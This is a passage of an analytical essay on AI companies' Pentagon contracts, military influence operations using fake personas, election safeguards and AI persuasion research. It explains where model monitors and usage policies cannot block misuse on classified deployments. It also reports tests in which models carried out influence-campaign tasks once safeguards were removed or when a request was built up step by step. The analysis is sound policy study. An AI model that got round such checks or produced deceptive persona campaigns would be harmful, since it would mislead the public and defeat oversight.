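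OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today, so relaxing them later would not loosen the contract's limits. It has made no similar statement about the law on influence operations. Section 398(c), which bars the Pentagon from secretly influencing American opinion, therefore seems to apply only through the general word "lawful". If Congress repealed it, task 5 could become a lawful purpose under the published clause. OpenAI would then have to rely on its own principles or on unreleased contract terms.

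### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use AI. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Michael called Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude "not democratic".

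This argument is fairly strong for foreign influence operations. Congress has affirmed the Pentagon's power to conduct them, decided who must approve them and barred it from targeting American audiences. A supplier that banned a lawful campaign would be substituting its judgment for a decision Congress had made. But democratic control also requires that someone outside the Pentagon can find out what it is doing and stop it. Congress can be notified too late to stop a campaign, and American diplomats objected to the one against the Chinese vaccine but did not stop it.

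The Pentagon also defended its demand by denying any interest in the disputed uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, Anthropic's restrictions would have limited the Pentagon very little. A ban on invented personas abroad would have limited it more, since it has used them before and SOCOM wants better tools for influencing foreign audiences. The Pentagon would probably have fought such a ban at least as hard, which gave the companies a practical reason not to propose one.

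The companies accept much of the Pentagon's argument. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Altman told OpenAI's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions". Anthropic claims only the right to decide what it will sell, and it accepts that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. OpenAI relies more on keeping control of its safeguards. Under either approach, a company that disapproved of a specific influence campaign would have little ground to object once the contract was in force, unless the Pentagon had already accepted a general rule on influence operations.

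Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI and armed conflict, told The Intercept that the 2025 contracts show a much closer collaboration than outsiders had understood, which casts "some doubt on the supposed contractual limits" that the companies announced. Close collaboration gives a company a financial reason to interpret its limits narrowly, but it does not prove that the limits are false, because a company can help an army with most things and refuse a few.

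Tillipman objects to both sides' use of what she calls "regulation by contract". A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the public has no part in negotiating it. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote important terms within days, and Altman announced the changes on social media. A statute takes longer to pass, but it applies to every supplier and lasts until lawmakers change it in public.

She also doubts that a supplier could enforce a contractual limit in time. When the limit depends on what the law allows, the government interprets the law first and acts on that reading. Under an ordinary federal contract, the supplier usually has to keep performing while it pursues a claim, and the remedy is usually money. The usual disputes statute does not cover "other transactions", so a supplier has only the procedure it negotiated. It may be able to terminate the agreement, but by then the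 government has already used the model. In an influence campaign, the government could finish using fake accounts before anyone ruled on whether the contract allowed them.

Competition weakens any limit that one company obtains alone. The Pentagon has several suppliers, so if one refused to write posts for invented citizens, a unit with a lawful order could ask another. Altman predicted that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". He was describing a competitor, so his prediction is poor evidence of xAI's actual terms.

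Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. Congress already regulates approval, notice and audience for influence operations. It has not decided whether the military's messages must be true, whether their supposed speakers must be real people, or how much of a campaign may be run by software alone. A law on these points would apply to the Pentagon whichever model it used. But Congress may never pass one, and Tillipman thinks OpenAI's technical safeguards may be the most meaningful protection available in the meantime, because they can block a use before it happens.

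## Enforcement inside government systems

A technical safeguard can stop a soldier from misusing a model only if it runs on the system the soldier uses and someone has set it to detect that misuse. On public services such as ChatGPT, the company that made the model also runs it, so its investigators can read suspicious prompts and close accounts. Governments often use the same models through systems run by a contractor, a cloud provider or the armed forces. The company may then be unable to read prompts, block answers or find out when someone has broken its rules.

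The best evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, in which both sides had to describe how Claude worked on military systems. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Lin's August ruling in Anthropic's favour, lists the undisputed facts. This part of the record is fairly reliable. Anthropic had a reason to play down its control, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage operations, but the government submitted nothing to rebut Anthropic's evidence and backed away from its claim that the company had hidden access.

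### Unclassified systems

A civilian agency may use the commercial version of a model. According to the ruling, commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model suit the agency's work.

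The episode suggests that unwanted refusals get fixed quickly because the customer complains, but an agency that asked for fake personas and received them would have no reason to tell anyone.

The Pentagon controls access to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. It can presumably record what its staff ask and cut off a user, but it is unclear whether the AI companies also receive the prompts. The companies' rules may not apply there anyway. If a supplier accepted the Pentagon's demand to drop its usage restrictions, it would have no rule to enforce against staff who used the platform to run a lawful campaign with fake personas.

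### Contractors and cloud providers

In 2023, the Pentagon was already using OpenAI's models through Microsoft, although OpenAI still banned military use. Microsoft had licensed the technology and offered it on its Azure cloud under different policies, according to OpenAI employees cited in TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. The Pentagon's contract was with Microsoft, so OpenAI's ban did not prevent this use. Microsoft also ran the service, so it was presumably the company that could keep records of use and suspend the customer, while OpenAI would have relied on Microsoft to report problems.

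To bring Claude to the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic supplied the model, Palantir built it into software, and Amazon provided the cloud. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. As of January 2026, that policy permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as the analysis of foreign intelligence that Anthropic has described publicly. The ruling mentions no exception for influence operations.

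If a military unit broke that policy, Anthropic would probably have had to raise it with the contractor. The contractor would have been better placed to notice the breach, but would have had a financial reason not to accuse its customer.

An Anthropic executive's comment to a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation reached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, who took it as questioning whether the use was proper. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive's concern was technical, legal or moral, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael still cited the incident in the memorandum that justified designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so other companies could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to ask how the government uses their models.

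A contractor may also run a campaign for the government from an ordinary commercial account, as STOIC apparently did for the Israeli ministry. The AI company can then see the prompts, so it is most likely to catch operations run this way.

### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic calls it "less prone to refuse" requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. An ordinary model may refuse to work with a document marked secret, which would make it useless to an intelligence analyst. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 and began removing Anthropic's products a year later.

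The term "military operations" is broad enough to include psychological operations. Anthropic has trained Claude Gov to accept secret documents, but the model may still refuse to create fake personas of foreign citizens, and Anthropic has not published how it responds to such requests.

Claude Gov's monitoring was much weaker than the commercial model's. It recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The Pentagon or a contractor could presumably read them, though the ruling does not identify who did. A high score would have helped only if whoever read it considered the request a problem.

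Anthropic also could not read the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model is static, so updating it means replacing it. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that an Anthropic witness told the court the company could replace a model only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. The Pentagon and the cloud providers tested each new model first, without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concludes that the company could influence the military's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment".

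The usage policy did not make up for this. Judge Lin called it "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic says the policy gives it no special ability to oversee or second-guess government operations. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. If he could not tell whether Claude was used in such a widely reported strike, Anthropic would be even less likely to learn of fake accounts that the military was trying to hide.

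Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted a more active role. According to his sworn declaration, the company's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their red lines. Even if this is accurate, Anthropic would have had to rely on the Pentagon to call, because the company could not see when anyone was about to cross a red line.

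Training was therefore the only layer Anthropic controlled that could block a request. Anthropic could have trained Claude Gov to refuse persona work whatever the contract allowed. The Pentagon's tests would probably have revealed this, and the government has treated such restrictions as a danger in themselves. At a hearing in May 2026, the government warned of limits in the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the September ruling that upheld the second designation, the majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company that wants its model to refuse persona work would be wise to tell the Pentagon in advance,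 but the Pentagon could then buy a different model.

### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI says it has much more control over its Pentagon deployment than Anthropic had. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, inside safety systems that the company operates and can update. Cleared engineers help the military use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

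The facts in Judge Lin's ruling largely bear out OpenAI's criticism of labs that rely on usage policies, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic's other protections on Claude Gov were the model's training and a monitor that Anthropic could not read. But OpenAI described its own system at the start of the contract, when part of it did not yet exist. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reported in March that the company "plans to build" the technical enforcement. Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though he was writing as a competitor, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

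Each safeguard would affect an influence operation differently.

**Cloud-only deployment.** OpenAI presents this restriction mainly as a barrier to autonomous weapons, which would need a model running on or near the weapon. A unit can still generate fake posts in the cloud and publish them later. The restriction still helps because the unit never receives the model's weights, so it cannot retrain the model to stop refusing, as it could with Llama.

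**Classifiers** are the most likely to catch persona work, because they can screen every request. OpenAI also has years of examples from the operators it has banned from ChatGPT. However, it describes the classifiers as a way to verify that nobody crosses its three red lines, none of which covers influence operations. It adds that the safety systems cover "these principles and others" but doesn't name the others, so a check for deceptive campaigns is possible but unconfirmed.

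A cleared OpenAI engineer working at a regional command might well learn that a unit was writing posts under the names of invented people, but the engineer's job is to help the unit use the system. Cleared safety researchers have a more independent role, but they may not read individual requests.

OpenAI reserves termination for a breach of contract, and a properly approved campaign using fake personas abroad doesn't breach any of the published terms. Ending a contract that serves much of the military would also be an extreme response to one unit's fake accounts.

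OpenAI therefore seems able to detect an influence operation, but its published contract gives it little basis for objecting to a lawful one. Anthropic's contract may well have banned disinformation campaigns, but the company had no way of detecting them.

### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

OpenAI can agree to loosen safeguards it controls, and in 2026 the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse. The request, which The Intercept reported in September, appears in a document labelled "P00003", an expansion of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. The document lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". In a separate document signed on 6 February, OpenAI and the government indicated that they had agreed to an expanded version of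 P00003.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. According to Biddle, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that it "was not the final version" and that the government would provide the "correct document" at some point. No corrected contract appears to have come out since.

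The two denials differ slightly. Nate Evans, OpenAI's spokesman, said the company had never agreed to the phrase. He said the Pentagon proposed it in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said only that the phrase "does not appear in any active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier version, since replaced, included it. The February signatures are the main reason to doubt Evans's account, but they may apply to a different version of P00003.

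The 27 February contract for classified networks could help settle the matter. It has the same heading on testing and refining mission models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

Both sides accept that the Pentagon asked for the phrase, but the document does not specify which requests the model should stop refusing, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon wanted help with propaganda. The Pentagon may have been thinking of weapons work, since the consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

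Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". That would contradict OpenAI's promise not to supply models with their "guardrails off". The phrase could also describe a model that rarely refuses but runs with filters that still block some of its answers. In either case, the model itself would be less likely to refuse a unit's request for fake personas, and more would depend on OpenAI's classifiers.

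### Who can see and stop a request

The table compares the main ways a government user can reach a model. Several entries are inferences because the companies and the Pentagon have not published the details.

| Route | Who holds the logs | Who can refuse or suspend | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The AI company | The AI company | Its automated systems and investigators |
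| GenAI.mil | Presumably the Pentagon; suppliers' access is unclear | The model, through training; the Pentagon, by removing a user | Probably the Pentagon |
| Cloud reseller, such as Azure | Presumably the reseller | The reseller; the model, through training | The reseller, if it checks |
| Claude Gov through contractors, classified | The Pentagon or its contractors, not Anthropic | The model, through training; the Pentagon. Anthropic could only withhold new models or end its agreements | The Pentagon or a contractor |
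| OpenAI's classified cloud | Unclear, but OpenAI says it can verify its red lines independently | OpenAI, through its safeguards or by ending the contract; the Pentagon | OpenAI's classifiers or cleared staff, if they look for it |

### Following one request

Suppose a psychological operations unit wants 200 posts from invented residents of a foreign port city, all supporting an agreement with the US Navy. The defense secretary has approved the campaign, so it is legal under American law.

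If the unit uses an ordinary account, the model may refuse, since the request plainly breaks OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. But models don't refuse reliably, as the Kenyan operator's batches of tweets showed. If the model complies, the filters have a better chance of catching the operation, because 200 residents pressing the same opinion form a pattern that a single comment does not. If the filters miss it too, the company still has the prompts, and its investigators might trace the posts and close the account without realising that the customer was the US military.

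On OpenAI's classified system, the first step depends on how readily the supplied model complies, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The classifiers would flag the posts only if OpenAI had set them to look for fake personas. If they blocked the request, the unit could reply that its campaign was lawful and that the contract allowed it. If they only flagged it, a cleared researcher might read the posts but would have to ask the Pentagon whether the defense secretary had approved the campaign, because the text would not show it. OpenAI could then tighten its safeguards or let the work continue, and secrecy rules would probably keep the public from learning which it chose.

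The process would have had fewer steps with Claude Gov as it ran on the Pentagon's networks. The model would either have refused because of its training or written the posts. The monitor would have recorded risk scores without stopping anything. Anthropic could see neither the request nor the scores, so any review would have been up to the Pentagon and its contractors.

The posts must leave the classified network to reach readers on the open internet, so someone has to transfer them and publish them from fake accounts, which Meta or X may detect. If the posts had been generated on a public service, the AI company could then have matched them to a customer's prompts. Anthropic could not have done this for Claude Gov, so even if Meta had exposed the whole campaign, Anthropic would have had no way to tell that its model had written the posts. The defence committees in Congress would probably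 have known more than Anthropic, because the Pentagon must notify them of each new plan.

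## Election commitments and the charge of a double standard

Outsiders can seldom see what a government does with a model, so they have to judge AI companies partly by their public promises. The best-known promises concern elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all said they will help protect voters from deception. Critics accuse them of a double standard because they also sell to the US armed forces, which have deceived people abroad by posing as ordinary citizens.

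### The Munich accord of 2024

In February 2024, a group of technology companies announced a voluntary agreement on fake election media at the Munich Security Conference. *Global*, a briefing from the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists 20 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X, but not xAI or Mistral. The conference's own page, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, gives a later count of 27.

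The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines deceptive content narrowly, as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that either fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, officials and other important figures, or mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. The companies that signed it promised to work towards labelling realistic AI media, to assess their models for this risk, to look for fakes on their own platforms and to tell the public what they were doing.

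Little of this restricts government influence work. The definition leaves out written text, so it would not have covered forty invented residents who only write comments. The accord also excludes models intended mainly for business-to-business ("enterprise") uses, which probably include models supplied to an army under contract. The companies committed to these steps only "through 2024". Within its limits, though, the accord applied equally to friends and rivals. A faked recording of a foreign candidate, made with a public tool, would have counted as deceptive content whether the officer behind it was Russian or American.

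Some politicians still treat the companies' promises as binding. On 21 October 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat running for re-election, said he had written to 25 technology companies that had promised to remove or label AI-made election fakes. He said they had "hugely failed" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). If he meant the Munich accord, its steps had lapsed almost two years earlier, and the signatories had only promised to seek to address such fakes "appropriately".

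### The companies' own election rules

Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI said it did not want its technology "to be used to deceive voters", and endorsed a US Senate bill against deceptive AI media about federal candidates. Anthropic's rules were stricter. In *Preparing for global elections in 2024*, the company said that candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that posed as them, and that nobody could use it for targeted political campaigns.

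In September 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ban on lobbying and campaign content to cover only deception, disruption and voter targeting. It said it had originally banned all such content because nobody knew how AI-generated material would affect democratic processes. Under the new rules, a volunteer could ask Claude to draft a leaflet on housing policy, but not to write letters from invented constituents or messages to voters selected using their personal data. Anthropic said it still took the risks seriously.

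The narrower ban is easier to defend, since a truthful leaflet does no harm merely by being political. It also suits governments, because a ministry may now use Claude to promote a policy to its own citizens if it identifies itself and tells the truth. The rule on targeting lasted only until nine days after the 2026 US midterm elections, when Anthropic's current policy took effect without it.

OpenAI kept a wider ban. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if it is honest. Campaign staff may still use OpenAI's products for internal briefings, planning, translation and everyday writing. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) points out that this contrasts with OpenAI's formal policy, which bans political campaigning outright. A campaign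 that read only the policy would conclude that it could not use ChatGPT at all. OpenAI evidently feels free to narrow a written ban in a blog post, and it could do the same for a government customer in a private letter.

### What the companies did for the midterms

OpenAI's preparations for the vote of 3 November 2026 dealt mostly with election information and fake images. ChatGPT gave voting rules and locations from the nonprofit Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press. OpenAI added invisible watermarks to its images and previewed a public tool that checks for them. If a user asked for a picture of election interference, the model produced a cartoon, to reduce the risk that someone would mistake it for evidence. OpenAI refused political advertising and offered voting machine makers free access to models for cyber defence.

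In the last week of the campaign, OpenAI also ran a "war room" to watch for models acting on their own and customers breaking its terms, according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) describes it as an Election Operations Center for monitoring misinformation and supporting voters.

Anthropic, whose models do not generate images, published more about its testing. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. In longer simulated conversations, in which a user built up an influence operation step by step, Opus responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 90 percent. So a patient operator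 would sometimes have got help from the model before any monitoring caught him.

Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards on, but Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks when the safeguards were removed. Anthropic judged that these models, from spring 2026, would still need substantial human direction, though later ones are probably better at it. The result matters for government customers because SOCOM wants a system of this kind, and because only training and safeguards kept the models from doing the work.

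Other companies offered less. Bernard found that, as of June, Google's election page did not discuss how it stopped people from making deceptive content with Gemini or with Veo, its video generator. Meta's statement had nothing on safeguards for Llama, and xAI had no clear election policy. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* that senior Democrats in Congress warned social media and AI companies of "backsliding" on 20 October. They wanted stronger protection against false voting information, deceptive AI content and foreign influence campaigns.

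The Brennan Center, a research institute that works on voting and democracy, tested popular chatbots between February and August and again in October. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Ahmed (2026), who worked on the study, concluded in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that significant flaws remained.

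### Whether the promises cover governments

None of these promises exempts governments, and OpenAI's apply to elections "around the world". A military unit that used an ordinary account to influence a foreign election would break OpenAI's ban on election interference, and would break Anthropic's rules if it used fake voters to do it. But in their election statements, both companies promise only to enforce their usage policies. Those policies now let the companies agree on different terms with a government, and neither has publicly ruled out changing its terms for election work.

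Suppose an allied country holds a referendum on its port agreement with the US Navy, and an American unit wants to sway the vote using fake personas of local residents. The US statutes on military influence operations do not protect foreign voters, so with the right approvals, a contract for "all lawful purposes" would seem to permit the campaign. OpenAI would have to base any objection on its unpublished contract terms or its general promise not to allow manipulation at scale. Anthropic's position would depend on its government addendum, which is also unpublished.

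A government's own voters have more protection. OpenAI's principles for national security work rule out helping officials circumvent elections, and Anthropic ties its exceptions to the customer's legal authority, which the Pentagon lacks at home. But these commitments cover lawbreaking and evasion, and a government that openly uses AI to praise itself to its own citizens may be doing neither.

The enforcement methods are also designed for public users. Anthropic's election statement describes automated classifiers and a team that investigates coordinated abuse, but Anthropic could not read Claude's conversations on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its published test results are for the commercial models, so they are a poor guide to Claude Gov, which Anthropic trained to refuse less.

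### The Department of Homeland Security's videos

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is an example of a government openly using commercial AI on its own public. The department published an inventory of its AI systems in late January 2026, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The inventory lists Google's Veo 3 and Adobe Firefly, which both generate video, for "editing images, videos or other public affairs materials". Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos* reports that DHS estimated it had between 100 and 1,000 licences for the tools.

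The department's agencies were then posting heavily on social media in support of President Trump's deportation campaign. Some posts celebrated "Christmas after mass deportations", some showed the faces of people agents had arrested, and others recruited new agents. Several videos looked AI-generated, but Government Technology stresses that nobody could establish whether AI had made a particular video, or which company's tool had been used, because labels can be lost when someone uploads the file to another site. Google watermarks Veo's output, and by June users could ask Gemini to check for that watermark, though the check detects only Google's watermark and works only if it is intact.

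DHS calls this work public affairs, which in American military doctrine means factual and open communication. A post explaining how to apply for a job at the department fits that description, but a realistic AI-generated scene of grateful citizens watching an arrest would not, even on an official account, because it shows an event that never happened in order to evoke a feeling. Such a scene would pass Yadav and colleagues' test on visible sources but fail their test on the quality of information. Nothing published about the inventory shows that DHS made one, but the tools can do so in minutes.

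The White House has defended a related practice, posting altered images, by vowing that "the memes will continue", according to Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026). David Rand, a misinformation researcher at Cornell University, said the word "meme" seemed intended to pass off an altered picture as humour. Because a joke needs no correction, the label lets a government publish a false picture under its own name without defending it as true.

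DHS money also paid for a campaign much closer to electioneering. On 20 September 2026, six weeks before the midterms, the government awarded an advertising agency a $20 million contract, and television advertisements featuring the president began within days. ABC News' *Pro-Trump ad campaign was financed by DHS* (2026) traces the money to an account for "commemorative events" at Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS. The White House called the advertisements educational public service announcements and compared them with earlier administrations' notices about health insurance. Critics in both parties called them a misuse of public money that probably broke the law against government propaganda, according to PBS News' *Homeland Security spending $20M in taxpayer funds for pro-Trump ads* (2026).

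Bauer (2026) argues in *The Illegality of Trump's Taxpayer-Funded "Public Service Announcements"* that the advertisements were illegal but that any consequences will probably depend on Congress. He notes that each one carried a disclaimer that the government had paid for it. Hausmann reports in *Trump propaganda ads funded by taxpayers to stop, DHS says* that by 11 October DHS had said the advertisements would stop. In court, DHS did not directly address whether they were legal and argued instead that the plaintiffs had suffered no harm.

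None of these reports says that AI produced the advertisements, so they are not evidence against any AI company, but the advertisements can still be used to test the companies' rules. One praised the administration's tax cuts and presented Trump as a defender against communism, socialism and Marxism. If an official had asked ChatGPT for a hundred versions of it, OpenAI's ban on scaled messages for or against "a candidate, political party or ballot measure" might not have applied, because Trump was not on the ballot. OpenAI's formal ban on political campaigning fits this case better. Anthropic's rules would have allowed the script if its claims were accurate, because the government was open about paying for the advertisement.

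The answer would change if the government hid its role. In August 2026 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued two DHS agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection, for records of their work with online content creators (Sandoval, 2026, in *Uncovering how public money funds government propaganda*). If an agency paid or supplied creators who didn't disclose it, viewers would be hearing from the government without knowing it. This would be the same as task 5, except that the speakers would be real people, and Anthropic's new rule on hidden sponsors would forbid using Claude for it. The lawsuit doesn't establish that this happened.

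### How much AI can persuade

The charge of a double standard matters little unless AI persuasion works. The best large study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

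A typical conversation moved opinion by an average of roughly 9 points along the scale, which does not mean that 9 percent of people changed sides. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by about 16 points, and those who initially disagreed by about 26. A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

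GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message. The difference was 2.9 points, which implies that the message alone moved readers by about 7 points. Most fake personas so far have posted comments, so the 7-point figure is more relevant to them, and it applies only to people who read the whole text. The system on SOCOM's wish list would answer individual posts, which is closer to a conversation.

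Several of the findings bear on the companies' rules:

- Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.4 points on average. OpenAI's Model Spec restricts tailored political persuasion and is more relaxed about general arguments, but in these experiments the general arguments did nearly all the work.
- Instructions to use facts and evidence worked best. They raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points compared with simply telling the model to be persuasive.
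- The most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. In the conversations designed for maximum effect, about 30 percent of the factual claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16 percent.
- Deliberate lying did not help. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

A government that wanted only an honest, signed broadcast could therefore spread falsehoods nobody had ordered, because it had asked for the most persuasive version. An officer would have to check every claim. But the result on lying also weakens the case for disinformation, because a government that sticks to real evidence may lose little persuasive power. The study does not show whether hiding the speaker helps, because it did not compare the same message from an invented neighbour and from a foreign army.

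The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. With this help, a small version of Llama went from about 6 points to about 9, and matched or beat a much larger GPT-4o. An army or a hostile state could do something similar on its own computers. However, the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's service.

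Real campaigns would almost certainly have smaller effects. The participants were paid, had to exchange at least two messages, and stayed for nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this the most important limit, because it is unclear whether people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. If one person in a hundred had such a conversation, a 10-point shift among those people would move the population's average opinion by a tenth of a point. Opponents would also argue back.

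The study measured opinions on policies, not votes, and the researchers excluded topics that named individual politicians, so it is weak evidence about how people would choose between candidates. Its participants were British adults who spoke fluent English, while most targets of American psychological operations are neither British nor fluent in English. But the models date from before mid-2025, and newer ones may be more persuasive. The realistic danger is probably a modest effect on the minority of people who engage. That effect could still matter in a close referendum, and software can now produce it very cheaply.

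### Whether the companies favour their friends

Public accounts give limited support to the charge of a double standard. The written rules are the same for everyone, and OpenAI banned STOIC, although few of the published bans concern democracies. The larger difference is in access, because an American agency can negotiate exceptions that are unavailable in practice to Russia and Iran.

Whether this is unfair depends on the task. Few people would object if a company helped a democracy analyse Russian broadcasts but refused to help Russia analyse American ones, since a company may choose its customers. Creating fake citizens is a harder case because OpenAI and Anthropic condemn the method itself. If either company let an American unit use this method under contract, it would have to explain why the American operation was different. No company has published an exception for fake personas, so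 the charge is based on what the contracts do not rule out rather than on a proven case.

### Arguments for helping democracies

The usual reason for treating democratic governments differently is accountability. Legislatures can change the laws an elected government acts under, courts can overrule it, and voters can remove it. The Pentagon has to tell Congress about new psychological operations, and no comparable body supervises Russia's or China's. This difference is real, but people deceived by a foreign government cannot vote it out. The Filipinos who read the Pentagon's false posts about a Chinese vaccine had no representative in Washington. A defender could answer that the same is true of all foreign policy, including sanctions and war, and that democracies still restrain themselves because their own citizens care. But citizens can object only to campaigns they know about, and secrecy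 is meant to keep them from finding out.

Deterrence is another reason. In *Channeling Augustus*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Yayboke argues that "the best defense is a good offense". He wants the United States to use AI agents to find out which websites and platforms matter in a closed country, follow what people there discuss, and suggest whom to message and when. Humans would check the results at several points. Yayboke is the chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in this kind of work.

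He gives no evidence that such operations make rivals hold back. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and nobody can trace a secret campaign that works as planned. His own account of the fragmented internet also suggests a practical problem. China, Russia and Iran censor heavily, so their publics are the hardest to reach, while the publics of friendly and open countries are the easiest. An army that builds a system for running fake personas may therefore find it most useful against people who are not its enemies, as happened in the Philippines. The best reply is that offensive operations could still force censors to find and block more material. That is possible, but it justifies campaigns inside closed countries, not in Manila.

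The argument from competition is stronger. Major Coombs writes in his article for the Modern War Institute that American psychological operations teams are in such demand that they have to split into smaller groups to cover their regions. AI would let these groups produce and test more messages. He warns of a "strategic imbalance" if Russia and China automate their propaganda while the United States does not. He also mentions an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly pushed down the US stock market.

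If OpenAI and Anthropic refused all influence work, they would not stop Russia or China, which have other models. But if they refused only fake personas, democratic governments could still use their models for other influence work. Most of what Coombs describes is analysis, faster drafting and simulated audiences, which a unit can use to prepare signed messages. Anyone who also wants invented citizens has to show that they achieve something signed messages do not. In some cases they may. For example, a Russian conscript might read advice from a supposed fellow soldier when he would be afraid to open a page from the US Army. But that example supports a much narrower exception than a general permission, and true but unsigned messages might work almost as well.

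Yayboke himself accepts that the United States should never use these tools at home and that AI content should never encourage or excuse harm to civilians, a rule the anti-vaccine campaign would have broken. He adds that the country does not have to "play fair" against foreign targets who do not, but he leaves open whether that allows the use of fake citizens.

### Arguments against

Material meant for foreigners also reaches people at home. US law allows this if the military did not design the operation to influence Americans, but an American who reads a fake resident's post is still misled. AI makes the problem worse because it increases the volume and because, as Ahmed reports, most chatbots cannot tell users whether a picture is fake. Planners could reduce the spillover by keeping to languages and platforms that few Americans use, and a company could write this into a contract. But this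 would help little in the Philippines, where many people post in English.

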